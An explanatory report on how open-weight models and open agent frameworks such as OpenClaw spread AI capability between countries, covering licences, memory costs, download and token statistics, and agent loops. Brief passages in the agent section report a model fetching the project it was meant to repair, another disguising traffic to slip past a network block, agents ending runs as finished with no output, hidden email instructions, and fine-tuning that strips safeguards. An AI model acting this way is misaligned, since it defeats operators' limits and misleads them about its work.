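# Open-weight models, open agent frameworks and the spread of AI capability between countries

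## What open weights, agent frameworks and hosted access each hand over

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that calculates with them. Developers train the model by having computers process enormous quantities of text and gradually adjust the weights until the model predicts well which piece of text comes next. To answer a question, a computer converts the words to numbers, multiplies and adds using the weights to pick the next piece of text, and repeats this for each following piece. Anyone with a copy of the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model without the developer's help.

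A closed model's weights stay with its developer. Outsiders get hosted access, which means they use the model on the provider's machines through an app or a programming interface (API) that lets one program send requests to another. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. This distinction depends on security, since a thief who took a closed model's weights could turn it into something close to an open one. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

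People who hold a model's weights can also change them through fine-tuning, which is further training to alter the model's skills or behaviour. For instance, they can improve its performance in a minority language or stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

A model on its own only produces output. An agent framework, also called a harness, is software that lets a model plan, call tools such as a calendar or an email account, keep notes and act over many steps. OpenClaw's makers describe this widely used framework as an assistant that people run on their own devices and reach through chat services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Anyone may copy and alter its code.

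This matters to governments because they have tried to slow the spread of AI capability across borders. Their usual tool is the export control, a law that forbids sending listed goods, software or technology to foreign places or people, or requires a licence to do so. In October 2022 the United States put such controls on chip-making equipment and on the most powerful chips for training language models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). Customs officers can hold chips at a port, but a model can reach users abroad without any physical shipment, and how much else they receive depends on how the supplier provides it.

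### What the recipient holds and what the supplier keeps

Bengio and colleagues sort model releases into seven levels, from most closed to most open. At the first level, outsiders cannot use the model at all, as with Google's Flamingo. The second level allows use through an app, and the third through an API. The fourth also lets customers fine-tune the model through the API without receiving it, which OpenAI offers for GPT-5. The fifth level is the first at which developers release the weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. The last two levels add the training data and code, the sixth with restrictions on use and the seventh without. The levels do not cover frameworks, because they are ordinary software, but the same questions about access apply to them.

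| | Hosted access | Published weights | Published framework code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the recipient hold? | An account or an access key | A full copy of the model, to run and alter | A full copy of a program, to read, run and alter; it still needs a model |
| Can the supplier see its use? | Yes, requests pass through the provider's machines | No, apart from traces such as download counts | Very little, and users can switch that off |
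| Can the supplier change it? | Yes, for all users at once | Only by publishing a new version, which holders may ignore | Only by offering an update, which users may decline |
| Can the supplier withdraw it? | Yes | No | No |

Kimi K3 moved from hosted access to open weights in eleven days. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched the model on 16 July 2026 and at first offered it only through its own service. Demand exceeded the company's computing capacity, and it had to stop accepting new customers for a time. It published the weights on 27 July. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope*, a blog post of the same date, points out that anyone with the considerable computing resources required could then run K3 without dealing with Moonshot. The whole package takes up 1.56 terabytes and would fit on a two-terabyte drive.

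Most people who use an open-weight model never download it. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers already selling access to the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Their customers have hosted access in the full sense, because the provider can see their requests and close their accounts. But since the weights are public, a customer can switch to another company that runs the same model, or run it themselves.

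Once copies run on other people's machines, the developer can only guess how they are used. Meinhardt and colleagues list what outsiders can count: downloads, altered versions that people upload to platforms such as Hugging Face (the main public library of models), and usage figures from some cloud services. None of these covers a model running inside a company or a ministry, so no single source is complete. Any figure for how far a model has spread between countries has the same gap.

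OpenClaw's maintainers see slightly more. By default, each copy contacts the project once a day to check for updates, and users can also let it send anonymous statistics on the features they use. According to OpenClaw's documentation, one setting stops both. The maintainers have similarly little power to change existing copies. In the May 2026 documentation, the automatic updater was off unless the user turned it on, and a September version of OpenClaw's *Automatic updates* describes settings that block it altogether. A security fix doesn't reach a copy unless its owner installs the update or has turned on automatic updates.

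A licence can restore some of the control a supplier gives up by publishing a model. Moonshot AI lets people use, alter and resell K3 free of charge, with two main exceptions. A business that sells access to language models must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3". Interconnected calls the first threshold comically low, because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it, and argues that the resulting contracts give governments a transaction to regulate, which a download alone may not. But the licence mainly restrains companies that trade openly and have something to lose in court, since the model runs equally well for people who ignore the terms.

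### Why publication cannot be reversed

Each download is a complete working copy that does not expire or report back to the developer, and its owner can pass it on. A developer who regrets a release can ask Hugging Face or GitHub, the largest library of program code, to take the files down. Bengio and colleagues think that such removals are a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers. But removal does not affect copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere, and a motivated person will find one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also reports thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and deleting the original models would not remove these versions.

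The law also does little to help recall released weights. Moonshot's licence for K3 has no expiry date or recall clause, and even with a recall clause, someone would have to find everyone with a copy in each country.

A provider that finds a flaw in a hosted model can quickly fix it for every user. Once the weights are published, the developer can release a better version but can't make anyone switch to it, so the important decisions have to be made before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for testing the worst misuse a model would allow, including deliberate retraining for harm, while the weights are still private. It also calls for tools to trace harmful models already in circulation, on the ground that prevention alone won't be enough. Developers can also release a model in stages, giving it to progressively larger groups and watching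 for trouble, though this precaution works only until the final stage.

Permanence is also a large part of the appeal of open weights. A ministry that builds a service on hosted access can lose it through a price rise, a change of policy or a foreign government's order. If it holds the weights instead, it keeps the model and can keep its citizens' data on its own machines. Ukraine chose Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, as the basis for its national language model. In the foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026), Oleksandr Bornyakov, the acting minister responsible, defended the choice as a matter of sovereignty. Because released weights cannot be recalled, a supplier cannot cut Ukraine off, but a developer also cannot withdraw a dangerous model. I cannot see how a release could have one effect without the other, and none of the proposals above is presented as a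 way to separate them.

### Why open weights are not a recipe

Being able to download a model is far from being able to make it. The Open Source Initiative, which approves licences for open-source software, requires three things in its Open Source AI Definition: the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". The developer of an open-weight model need release only the weights. Even with all three, rebuilding a model is less certain than rebuilding ordinary software, which a programmer can do reliably from the source code. The organisation concedes in *Clarifying Misunderstandings About the Open Source AI Definition* that even a system's creators find it hard to repeat a training run reliably.

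Kimi K3 falls between the two. Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that Moonshot published a detailed technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure with the weights. Neither that list nor the licence's list of what it covers includes the training data. Willison credits Moonshot with keeping to "open weight" in its own materials, but Lv's headline uses "open-source", as does the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). The Tony Blair Institute uses "open-source AI" for open-weight models throughout. Readers of policy documents should check which meaning the writer intends.

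Engineers in a country that receives an open-weight model can run, study and fine-tune it, but they do not gain the data, experience or computers to train a successor. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer that has released one model's weights also does not have to release the next. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Qwen models, has tried keeping the most advanced version on its own cloud.

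### One company's agent, followed across borders

A hypothetical freight company in Nairobi, Kenya, wants an agent to answer customers' questions about their shipments. It chooses Kimi K3, which Moonshot trained in China. The company has no suitable computers, so it rents some from a data-centre operator in Malaysia. Nvidia designed their processors in the United States, and TSMC manufactured them in Taiwan. An engineer in Nairobi uses the rented computers to download the model's weights from Hugging Face, a US company. Moonshot uploaded the weights there and has no further part in the transfer. The files go to Malaysia and need never enter Kenya.

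The engineer then downloads OpenClaw from GitHub, which is owned by the US company Microsoft. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, wrote the framework, and a non-profit foundation now looks after it. The engineer installs it on an office computer in Nairobi and gives it the address of the model in Malaysia, a login for the shipment database and a WhatsApp account. WhatsApp belongs to Meta, another US company. When a customer in Kampala, Uganda, asks about a container, OpenClaw passes the question to the model, looks up the shipment at the model's request and sends the model's reply to the customer.

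Moonshot cannot see that exchange or stop it. The company also owes Moonshot no fee. Its replies to customers fall outside the licence's exemption for internal use, but it does not sell access to the model and is far too small to meet the other threshold. Hugging Face can delete its page for K3, but the copy in Malaysia would remain. OpenClaw's maintainers can only offer an update. Only the parties that still provide a service have real power over the agent. The Malaysian operator can switch off the machines, and Meta can close the WhatsApp account. Kenyan authorities can act against the company itself. If the operator pulls out, the company can load the same weights elsewhere, but only if someone will rent it the machines. The Tony Blair Institute describes this dependence when it warns that open models leave hardware and cloud services concentrated in a few firms and jurisdictions.

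If the company had bought hosted access from Moonshot instead, every customer's question would have gone to Moonshot's service, and Moonshot could have cut off the company's access by closing one account.

### Chronology

- **2023:** Meta released Llama 2 for download, though critics cited by the R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* objected to its limits on commercial use and on access to training data.
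- **January 2025:** DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, China, published R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and matched OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks.
- **November 2025:** Steinberger published the framework now called OpenClaw, under the name Warelay; Chinese developers later adapted it to domestic models and messaging apps.
- **June 2026:** The United States issued an order on Anthropic's models.
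- **July 2026:** Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service and published its weights eleven days later.
- **October 2026:** China produced draft controls on exporting models and agents.

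## How a downloaded model becomes a working system in another country

The freight company in Nairobi used Kimi K3 without changing it, so it needed little besides rented computers. A government or company that wants a model suited to its own language and records has more to do. Its engineers download the weights, check the files and the licence, compress the weights if the available machines are too small, load them, adapt the model and connect it to users. The download usually costs nothing, and most of the money goes on the machines that hold the weights and the people who adapt the model and keep it running.

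### Downloading and checking the files

K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download split into 96 pieces, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*, a Tom's Hardware article about a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. The download takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, or about a day and a half at 100 megabits per second. A broken connection mostly just delays it, because download software can fetch the missing pieces.

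Engineers then compare each file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one on the download page. A match shows that the copy is intact, but not how the model behaves. Some older file formats can hide code that runs when someone loads the weights, so many developers now use a format that stores only numbers. The engineers will often know little about the training data either. Kaffee and Longpre (2025), in *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power*, write that most of the models people downloaded in 2022 came with some meaningful information about their training data, but that by 2025 the proportion had fallen below 40 percent. The importing country therefore has to test a model to find out what it does.

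Developers change licence terms from one model to the next, so a company that has built a service on one version needs to check the licence again before switching to a newer one. DeepSeek restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its V3 model in December 2024, then published R1 a month later under a licence with almost no conditions. Meinhardt and colleagues saw this as part of a general loosening among Chinese developers, but Kaffee and Longpre found licences becoming more restrictive across Hugging Face as a whole. Moonshot's terms for K3 are also stricter than those for its previous model.

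### How much memory a model needs

A computer has to hold the weights in fast memory to run a model at a useful speed. The amount of memory follows from a simple rule:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model's weights are made up of individual numbers called parameters, which developers commonly store in 16 bits, or two bytes, each. Engineers can compress a model by rounding each number to fit in fewer bits, which is called quantization. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the usual methods divide the numbers into small blocks and store a scaling factor for each block. Rounding loses information, so the developer's published scores may no longer apply, and a team that compresses a model has to test it again.

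Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the weights, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each:

2,800,000,000,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 1,400,000,000,000 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the 1,400 gigabytes of weights alone need ten chips. The files Moonshot published total 1.56 terabytes and need twelve. Most of the difference comes from scaling factors. Moonshot's format adds an 8-bit factor for every 32 numbers, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per number and the total to about 1.49 terabytes. Some parts of the model probably use more bits, which would explain the rest.

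K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes and need forty chips if its weights were stored at 16 bits each. Moonshot already publishes them at 4 bits, having trained the model in its later stages to tolerate the rounding, so the recipient can't make the same saving again.

A model with 27 billion parameters is a very different proposition:

27,000,000,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 13,500,000,000 bytes, or 13.5 gigabytes

At 4 bits per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model takes 13.5 gigabytes, so a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold it and still run other programs. At 16 bits, the same model would need 54 gigabytes, which is more than most laptops have. Larger models can also run on good personal machines. Willison (2025) reported running versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and of GLM-4.5 Air, a 106-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on his own laptop. At 4 bits, these would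 take 15 and 53 gigabytes.

K3 does much less arithmetic than its size suggests. Moonshot divided most of the model into 896 groups of weights, known as experts, and the model uses 16 of them for each token (a piece of text, often part of a word). Each token therefore uses only 104 billion parameters, under 4 percent of the total. This reduces processing time but not the memory needed, because the next token may use different experts. Someone could leave the weights on an ordinary drive and read them as required, but 104 billion parameters at 4 bits each come to 52 gigabytes, which could take up to about ten seconds per token on a drive that reads 5 gigabytes a second.

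### What hosting costs, and who can run which models

K3 needs at least twelve H200 chips just to hold its weights. Running it also takes memory for the text of each conversation, and the amount grows as conversations get longer and more people use the model at once. Manufacturers usually sell H200s in servers of eight, so the practical minimum is two servers, or sixteen chips. Newer chips have more memory. The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, call for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and for several machines to serve the public. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's own configuration has 64 or more chips. Mozilla concludes that most people who have the weights can't run them.

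If a chip rents for 3 dollars an hour, sixteen would cost 48 dollars an hour, or about 35,000 dollars a month, whether or not anyone uses the model. According to Willison, Moonshot charged 15 dollars per million output tokens and 3 dollars per million input tokens for hosted access when it released the weights. At that price, 35,000 dollars buys about 2.3 billion output tokens. Customers with less traffic than this save money by using someone else's copy, so hosting K3 privately makes sense mainly for heavy users, or for those who will pay extra to keep their data on their own machines.

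| Model | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware that can hold them | Who can realistically run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An 8-billion-parameter model | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop | Almost anyone with a computer |
| A 27-billion-parameter model | 13.5 GB | A laptop with 32 GB of memory | An individual or small office |
| GLM-4.5 Air, 106 billion | 53 GB | An expensive laptop or one data-centre chip | A hobbyist with money, or a small company |
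| DeepSeek R1, 671 billion | 336 GB | Three 141 GB chips; in practice one eight-chip server | A university, ministry or medium-sized company |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB by the rule, 1.56 TB in fact | Two eight-chip servers | A cloud provider, large company or well-funded government |

Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) tracked fifteen notable releases from the four weeks to 14 July 2026. They ranged from a speech model with 556 million parameters to a model with 952 billion, whose weights would take up about 476 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter.

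People with smaller machines have to use less capable models. On Mozilla's chart, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 52.6 (10 points below the top score), and the best that fits on a single chip scored 40 (23 points below). A country whose institutions own a few servers therefore gets less capability than one with large data centres, even though both can download the same files. US chip restrictions widen this difference for some countries. Developers can narrow it by designing models for small machines. Thinking Machines, a US company, did this with Inkling-Small, which has a version that needs about 180 gigabytes of memory and fits on one of Nvidia's B300 chips.

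### Adapting the model and serving users

Training a model needs much more memory than running it. In a common method of full fine-tuning, each parameter takes about 16 bytes: two for the number itself, two for the correction calculated at each step, and twelve for a more precise copy and a running record of past corrections. A 27-billion-parameter model needs 432 gigabytes, or four H200 chips. K3 would need about 45 terabytes, or 318 chips, before counting the memory for the training text.

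Most teams can avoid this with an adapter. They leave the original weights alone and train a much smaller set of additional numbers that modify the model's calculations. The original weights can stay compressed during training, so one data-centre chip is enough to adapt a 27-billion-parameter model. The data often costs more than the training, because someone has to collect text in the local language, get permission to use it, and write or check example answers.

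Adaptation can go wrong in several ways. A model can lose old skills as it learns new ones, and it may stop refusing dangerous requests. If its developer chose a vocabulary mainly for English and Chinese, the model may break words in another language into many small tokens, which makes each answer slower and more expensive. A few thousand local examples won't fill every gap in the original training data, so a model can write fluent Swahili but still answer questions about Kenyan law poorly.

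The last step is to connect the model to users, and small mistakes here can waste the earlier work. K3 writes out its reasoning before it answers. Moonshot instructs programmers to send that reasoning back with each new message, because it trained K3 to use earlier reasoning. An engineer who deletes the reasoning to save memory may get worse answers without knowing why. The operator also needs staff to install security fixes, watch for abuse and add machines when demand rises.

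### National and city models with foreign foundations

Several governments have gone through these steps. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2) both build on Alibaba's Qwen. They add that Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model, also based on Qwen, two days after the June 2026 US order on Anthropic's models. They present the release as a response to that order. The city may have timed the announcement in response, but two days is very little time to fine-tune, test and publish a model, so it had probably chosen Qwen earlier for other reasons.

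Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives the same account of Singapore's model, Sea-Lion, and also describes two Japanese models. Rakuten, an internet company, launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with some funding from the government's national AI programme. People who opened its configuration files, which describe how a model is put together, found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. The same programme funded a model that Abeja, an AI company, built on Qwen.

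The evidence for these cases varies in quality. Anyone can check Rakuten's configuration files, while the claims about K2-Think and Rio come from a policy article that mentions them in passing. None of the accounts gives user numbers for the resulting models, so they are better evidence of which models engineers chose to build on than of which ones citizens rely on.

The think tank Rockbridge Network Korea examined 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. It found that 49.3 percent were built on Chinese models, 35.9 percent on American models and 14.9 percent on South Korean models, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*. Qwen alone accounted for 864 of them. In 2023 the Chinese share had been 1.2 percent and the American share 79.5 percent. Global Times is a Chinese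 state newspaper, but it took the figures from the South Korean press. Each model counts equally in these figures, whether it is a student's experiment or a bank's main system, and models that companies keep private are excluded. Unlike most statistics on open-weight models, the figures show where the models were adapted.

### Military use

Armed forces can adapt a published model in the same way. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had used a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama to build ChatBIT, a question-answering system for military purposes. A model of that size needs 26 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter, so it fits easily on one data-centre chip. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them against researchers in China who already had the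 weights. The researchers had described their work in an academic paper. Reuters did not show that any unit was using the system, and the Llama model it was built on was old by then.

Reuters reported in October 2025 that it had seen about a dozen tenders from Chinese military bodies that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Qwen. A tender is better evidence of serious interest than an academic paper, because the buyer intends to spend money. But it is only an invitation to bid, so it doesn't show that a supplier delivered anything or what the model would do once installed. These tenders also involve no transfer across a border, because the Chinese military can now get a capable open-weight model at home, which it could once get only from abroad.

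### What download counts measure

One press account put Hugging Face downloads of Chinese open models at over 328 million in August 2026. This can't be an all-time total, because *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) had already counted 1.15 billion by March. It more likely comes from the download figure on Hugging Face's public pages, which covers only the previous 30 days (Friedman, *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*). Those pages also include image, sound and other models, so a total for "Chinese models" depends heavily on which ones it includes.

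Lambert and Brand track downloads of about 1,500 language models. Hugging Face gave them monthly figures for six leading developers up to July 2025, and since then they have run a program that records every public model's download total each day. By March 2026 they had counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models, 723 million of American ones and 163 million of European ones. By their count, Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025.

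Other published totals are much larger, mainly because they cover more:

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1.15 billion by March 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | Chinese language models on a list of about 1,500; Hugging Face only |
| About 2.05 billion in 2026 (Hugging Face, through CCPIT) | All Qwen models; Hugging Face only |
| Over 3 billion by August 2026 (Alibaba, through CCPIT) | All Qwen models; all platforms and years |
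| Over 10 billion by July 2026 (Chinese industry ministry, through Global Times) | All Chinese open-source AI models; cumulative |

The two Qwen totals appear in *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), on the website of CCPIT, China's official trade promotion council. Alibaba and the ministry both have an interest in reporting large numbers. Lambert and Brand have an interest too, since they compile their figures partly to encourage investment in open models, but they publish their list of models and explain how they count.

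A download here means any request to the servers that hold a model's files. A company that tests its software automatically may fetch the same small model hundreds of times a day and add hundreds of downloads, while a ministry that downloads a model once and copies it to a thousand machines adds only one. Cloud companies often keep their own copies, so the count misses their customers' use. It also misses downloads from ModelScope, a Chinese platform similar to Hugging Face. Kaffee and Longpre describe a growing group of independent developers who compress and repackage other people's models, and say that one such version can affect adoption as much as the original release. A count limited to the original developer's page would miss downloads of these versions.

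Automatic downloads probably favour Qwen. Lambert and Brand think these downloads inflate the figures for small models in particular, and Alibaba publishes many of those. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from six competing organisations combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia. Lambert and Brand also removed abnormal spikes from the figures up to July 2025 but not from later ones. China's lead over the United States grew from 23 million downloads in August 2025 to 428 million in March 2026, almost entirely in the unfiltered period. The size of the lead is less certain, but Chinese models would very likely still lead after filtering, because their share of new adapted versions also rose, from 10 percent in November 2023 to 70 percent in February 2026.

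*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Kaffee, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller gap between Chinese and American developers. The study used Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025 and details on 851,000 models of every kind. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1 percent of all downloads and American developers 15.8 percent, figures that Meinhardt and colleagues also use. This narrow lead across all types of model is consistent with a much wider lead among language models in the months that followed.

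Download totals also give little information about the most capable models. theCUBE Research reports that, among models whose size is public, those with under one billion parameters account for 83 percent of all-time downloads and those with over 100 billion for about 1 percent. When Lambert and Brand compared downloads of large models only with those of similar size, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached 17 to 20 times the standard for their class, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well below it. American models may therefore be doing well among people who run larger models, even though Qwen's total is enormous.

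The national totals assign each download to the country where the model's developer has its headquarters, not the country where the person downloading it lives. This is their most important limitation for tracking the spread of capability between countries. Qwen downloads count toward China's total whether a student in Hangzhou or an engineer in Nairobi makes them.

### What OpenRouter's token shares measure

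OpenRouter publishes the number of tokens that each model on its marketplace processes, which is a better measure of use than download counts. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2024 to about 61 percent "among the top models" in 2026. The difference between these figures does not measure growth, because the first is a share of all traffic and the second is a share of the leading models' traffic. They also don't say how many models count as "top".

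The nearest available original data are in Lambert and Brand's report. OpenRouter gave them monthly figures for the ten most-used open models, and the Chinese share within that group rose from 2.8 percent to 72.7 percent in the fourteen months to January 2026. CNBC, as cited in Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, put Chinese models at only 6 to 13 percent of all use on the platform in February 2026, a figure that includes closed models. The gap is far more likely to come from the inclusion of closed models than from a sudden collapse in the use of Chinese ones, since there is no sign of a collapse between January and February.

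Counting only the top ten models can also produce misleading changes. Meta's measured share of open-model tokens fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero a year later because no Llama model was in the top ten, though customers may still have been using Llama through OpenRouter. A developer can disappear from the figures in the same way when its customers are spread across many versions of its models.

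By autumn 2026 Chinese models did lead on a wider measure. OpenRouter processed 172 trillion tokens in the week of 5 to 11 October, of which Global Times attributes 86.74 trillion to Chinese models and 18.97 trillion to American ones. The Chinese share was therefore 50 percent of all tokens, or 82 percent of the Chinese and American tokens combined. About 66 trillion tokens are in neither total. The five most-used models, all Chinese, account for about 82 trillion, which leaves less than 5 trillion for all other Chinese models on the platform, so the national totals probably cover only a short list of leading models. If so, the 82 percent figure applies only to that list, and China's share of all tokens could be anything from 50 percent upwards.

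OpenRouter's customers are not typical of AI users. They can change models by editing a line of code, so they switch quickly when a model is cheap or free to try. Global Times' *DeepSeek’s V4.1-Flash-1017 model tops global weekly usage rankings* reports that in the week of 19 to 25 October a free model from MiniMax, a Chinese company, came third with 13.7 trillion tokens, and that use of an updated DeepSeek model grew by 801 percent in one week. OpenRouter's data leave out large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and anyone who runs a model privately. The Nairobi company's copy of K3 would count as one download and no tokens, however many customers it served.

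Tokens also differ in value. A model that writes long chains of reasoning uses more tokens for the same task, and a cheap model attracts bulk work such as sorting documents. Closed providers took 96 percent of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to Linux Foundation figures that Tom's Hardware cites. Open models already handled a substantial part of the traffic then. The closed providers' share of revenue has probably fallen since, because the largest rise in Chinese use came after that period.

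## How an agent framework turns a model into a system that acts

Agents account for part of the growth in token counts. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine*, an agent can use five to thirty times as many tokens per task as a chat conversation. A chatbot usually calls the model once per question, while an agent framework calls it repeatedly and resends much of the earlier record each time. The model still only produces text, but the framework treats some of that text as a request to do something.

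### The agent loop

Most frameworks run some version of this loop:

1. Read the goal and any notes saved from earlier work.
2. Send the model the goal, the notes, the record so far and a list of available tools, and ask for the next step.
3. If the model requests a tool, confirm that the permissions allow it, and run it.
4. Check the result, for example by testing whether a file exists.
5. Add the result to the record.
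6. Go back to step 2, or stop if the work is finished or a limit on time, money or steps has run out.

The Nairobi freight company's agent can answer a customer in two passes. The model requests a shipment lookup in the first and writes the reply in the second. A harder task, such as repairing a program, can take a hundred passes.

The tools can be very basic. *Pairing Matters* (2026), a comparison of six frameworks for programming, includes mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. That is enough for most programming work, because a command line can start almost any other program.

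Many frameworks leave out step 4. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) compared five frameworks on small open-weight models, and four of the five stop when the model's output indicates that the task is finished. Of 357 usable runs, 127 produced none of the files the task called for. 85 of those ended normally, so an operator who looked only for error messages would have counted them as finished work.

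### Tools, memory, permissions and teams of agents

A framework needs a connector for each tool. The connector describes the tool to the model and translates the model's requests into a form the tool accepts. Connecting ten frameworks to fifty tools would take 500 separate connectors without a common standard, but only 60 with one, because each framework and each tool needs only its own side of the connection. Anthropic announced one such standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in late 2024, and other leading developers adopted it. *Agents of Change* (Krejsa and von Davier, 2025) describes MCP as a way to keep customers from becoming locked in to one company's interfaces. The paper also describes Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents from different developers hand tasks to each other.

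The framework also has to manage memory, because a model retains nothing between calls. Whatever the model needs to know about the task has to be in the text it receives, and that text has a maximum length. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the benchmark's official framework discarded the model's private reasoning after every move in a game and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

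Summaries can also leave out details the model needs. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a compression feature to a simple framework and had two models write whole programs from scratch. The feature cut the text sent to one model by 54 percent and to the other by 77 percent, but their scores fell by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because the compression removed details of the requirements. Some frameworks also keep notes between tasks. Hermes Agent, for instance, stores facts about the user and saves successful procedures as "skills" to load later.

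Permissions determine which of the model's requests the framework carries out. An operator can confine an agent to one folder, give it a read-only database login, or require a person's approval before it spends money. A program has to enforce these limits. Instructing the model to follow them is much weaker, since it may ignore those instructions or follow contrary ones hidden in an email it reads.

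In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) tested agents on programming problems with and without network restrictions. With the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs, and in 25 of them it downloaded the project it was supposed to repair. The researchers then blocked every address except the model's own. The block held even when Gemini 3.8 Flash once disguised a request as traffic to the permitted address. But whoever runs an open framework can also edit it, so its permissions protect operators who want them but can't stop an operator from removing them.

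A framework can also run several agents, each with its own instructions and record. One may write a program while another tests it, and people have combined open models in this way to find software flaws. The way the work is divided strongly affects the results. Hu and colleagues found that helpers designed for the particular task, such as one that compares the new program's behaviour with the original's, raised scores by 5.9 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 4.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. General-purpose helpers for design, coding and testing lowered both models' scores and increased the text sent to DeepSeek-V4-Pro by half.

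### Why checking and retrying matter

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose a task has 20 steps, every step must succeed, and each has a 95 percent chance of success that does not depend on the others. The chance of finishing the task is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36 percent

Now suppose the framework catches 80 percent of failures and retries each of those steps once, again with a 95 percent chance of success:

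0.95 + (0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.988 per step

0.988²⁰ ≈ 0.79, or 79 percent for the whole task

The model is no better than before, and the extra cost is small, because 20 steps need fewer than one retry on average. Most of the benefit depends on how many failures the framework notices:

| Failures caught | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| 40% | 96.9% | 53% |
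| 80% | 98.8% | 79% |
| All | 99.75% | 95% |

Unlimited retries would help much less than better checks. If the framework still caught only 80 percent of failures, it would finish just 81 percent of tasks even if it could retry forever.

Real steps are not independent. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Qwen models repeatedly looked up numbers and kept a running total. The models became less accurate as the run went on. Errors already in the record also made new errors more likely, in large models as well as small ones, but this effect disappeared when the models reasoned before each answer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a similar pattern in roughly 20 to 48 percent of failures on three more realistic agent benchmarks, though deciding which steps count as errors is partly a matter of judgement. The illustration also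 ignores that an agent may notice an early mistake ten steps later and correct it. Some steps are unsafe to retry. For example, if a payment went through but the confirmation was lost, a second attempt would pay twice.

The check also needs evidence from outside the model. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports that models asked to correct their own reasoning without such evidence do not reliably improve it, and sometimes make it worse. An agent can get this evidence by running a test or querying a database. In Dan and colleagues' data, agents that tested their work after the last change had roughly twice the odds of solving the problem. Some of that difference may be because an agent close to a solution has more to test.

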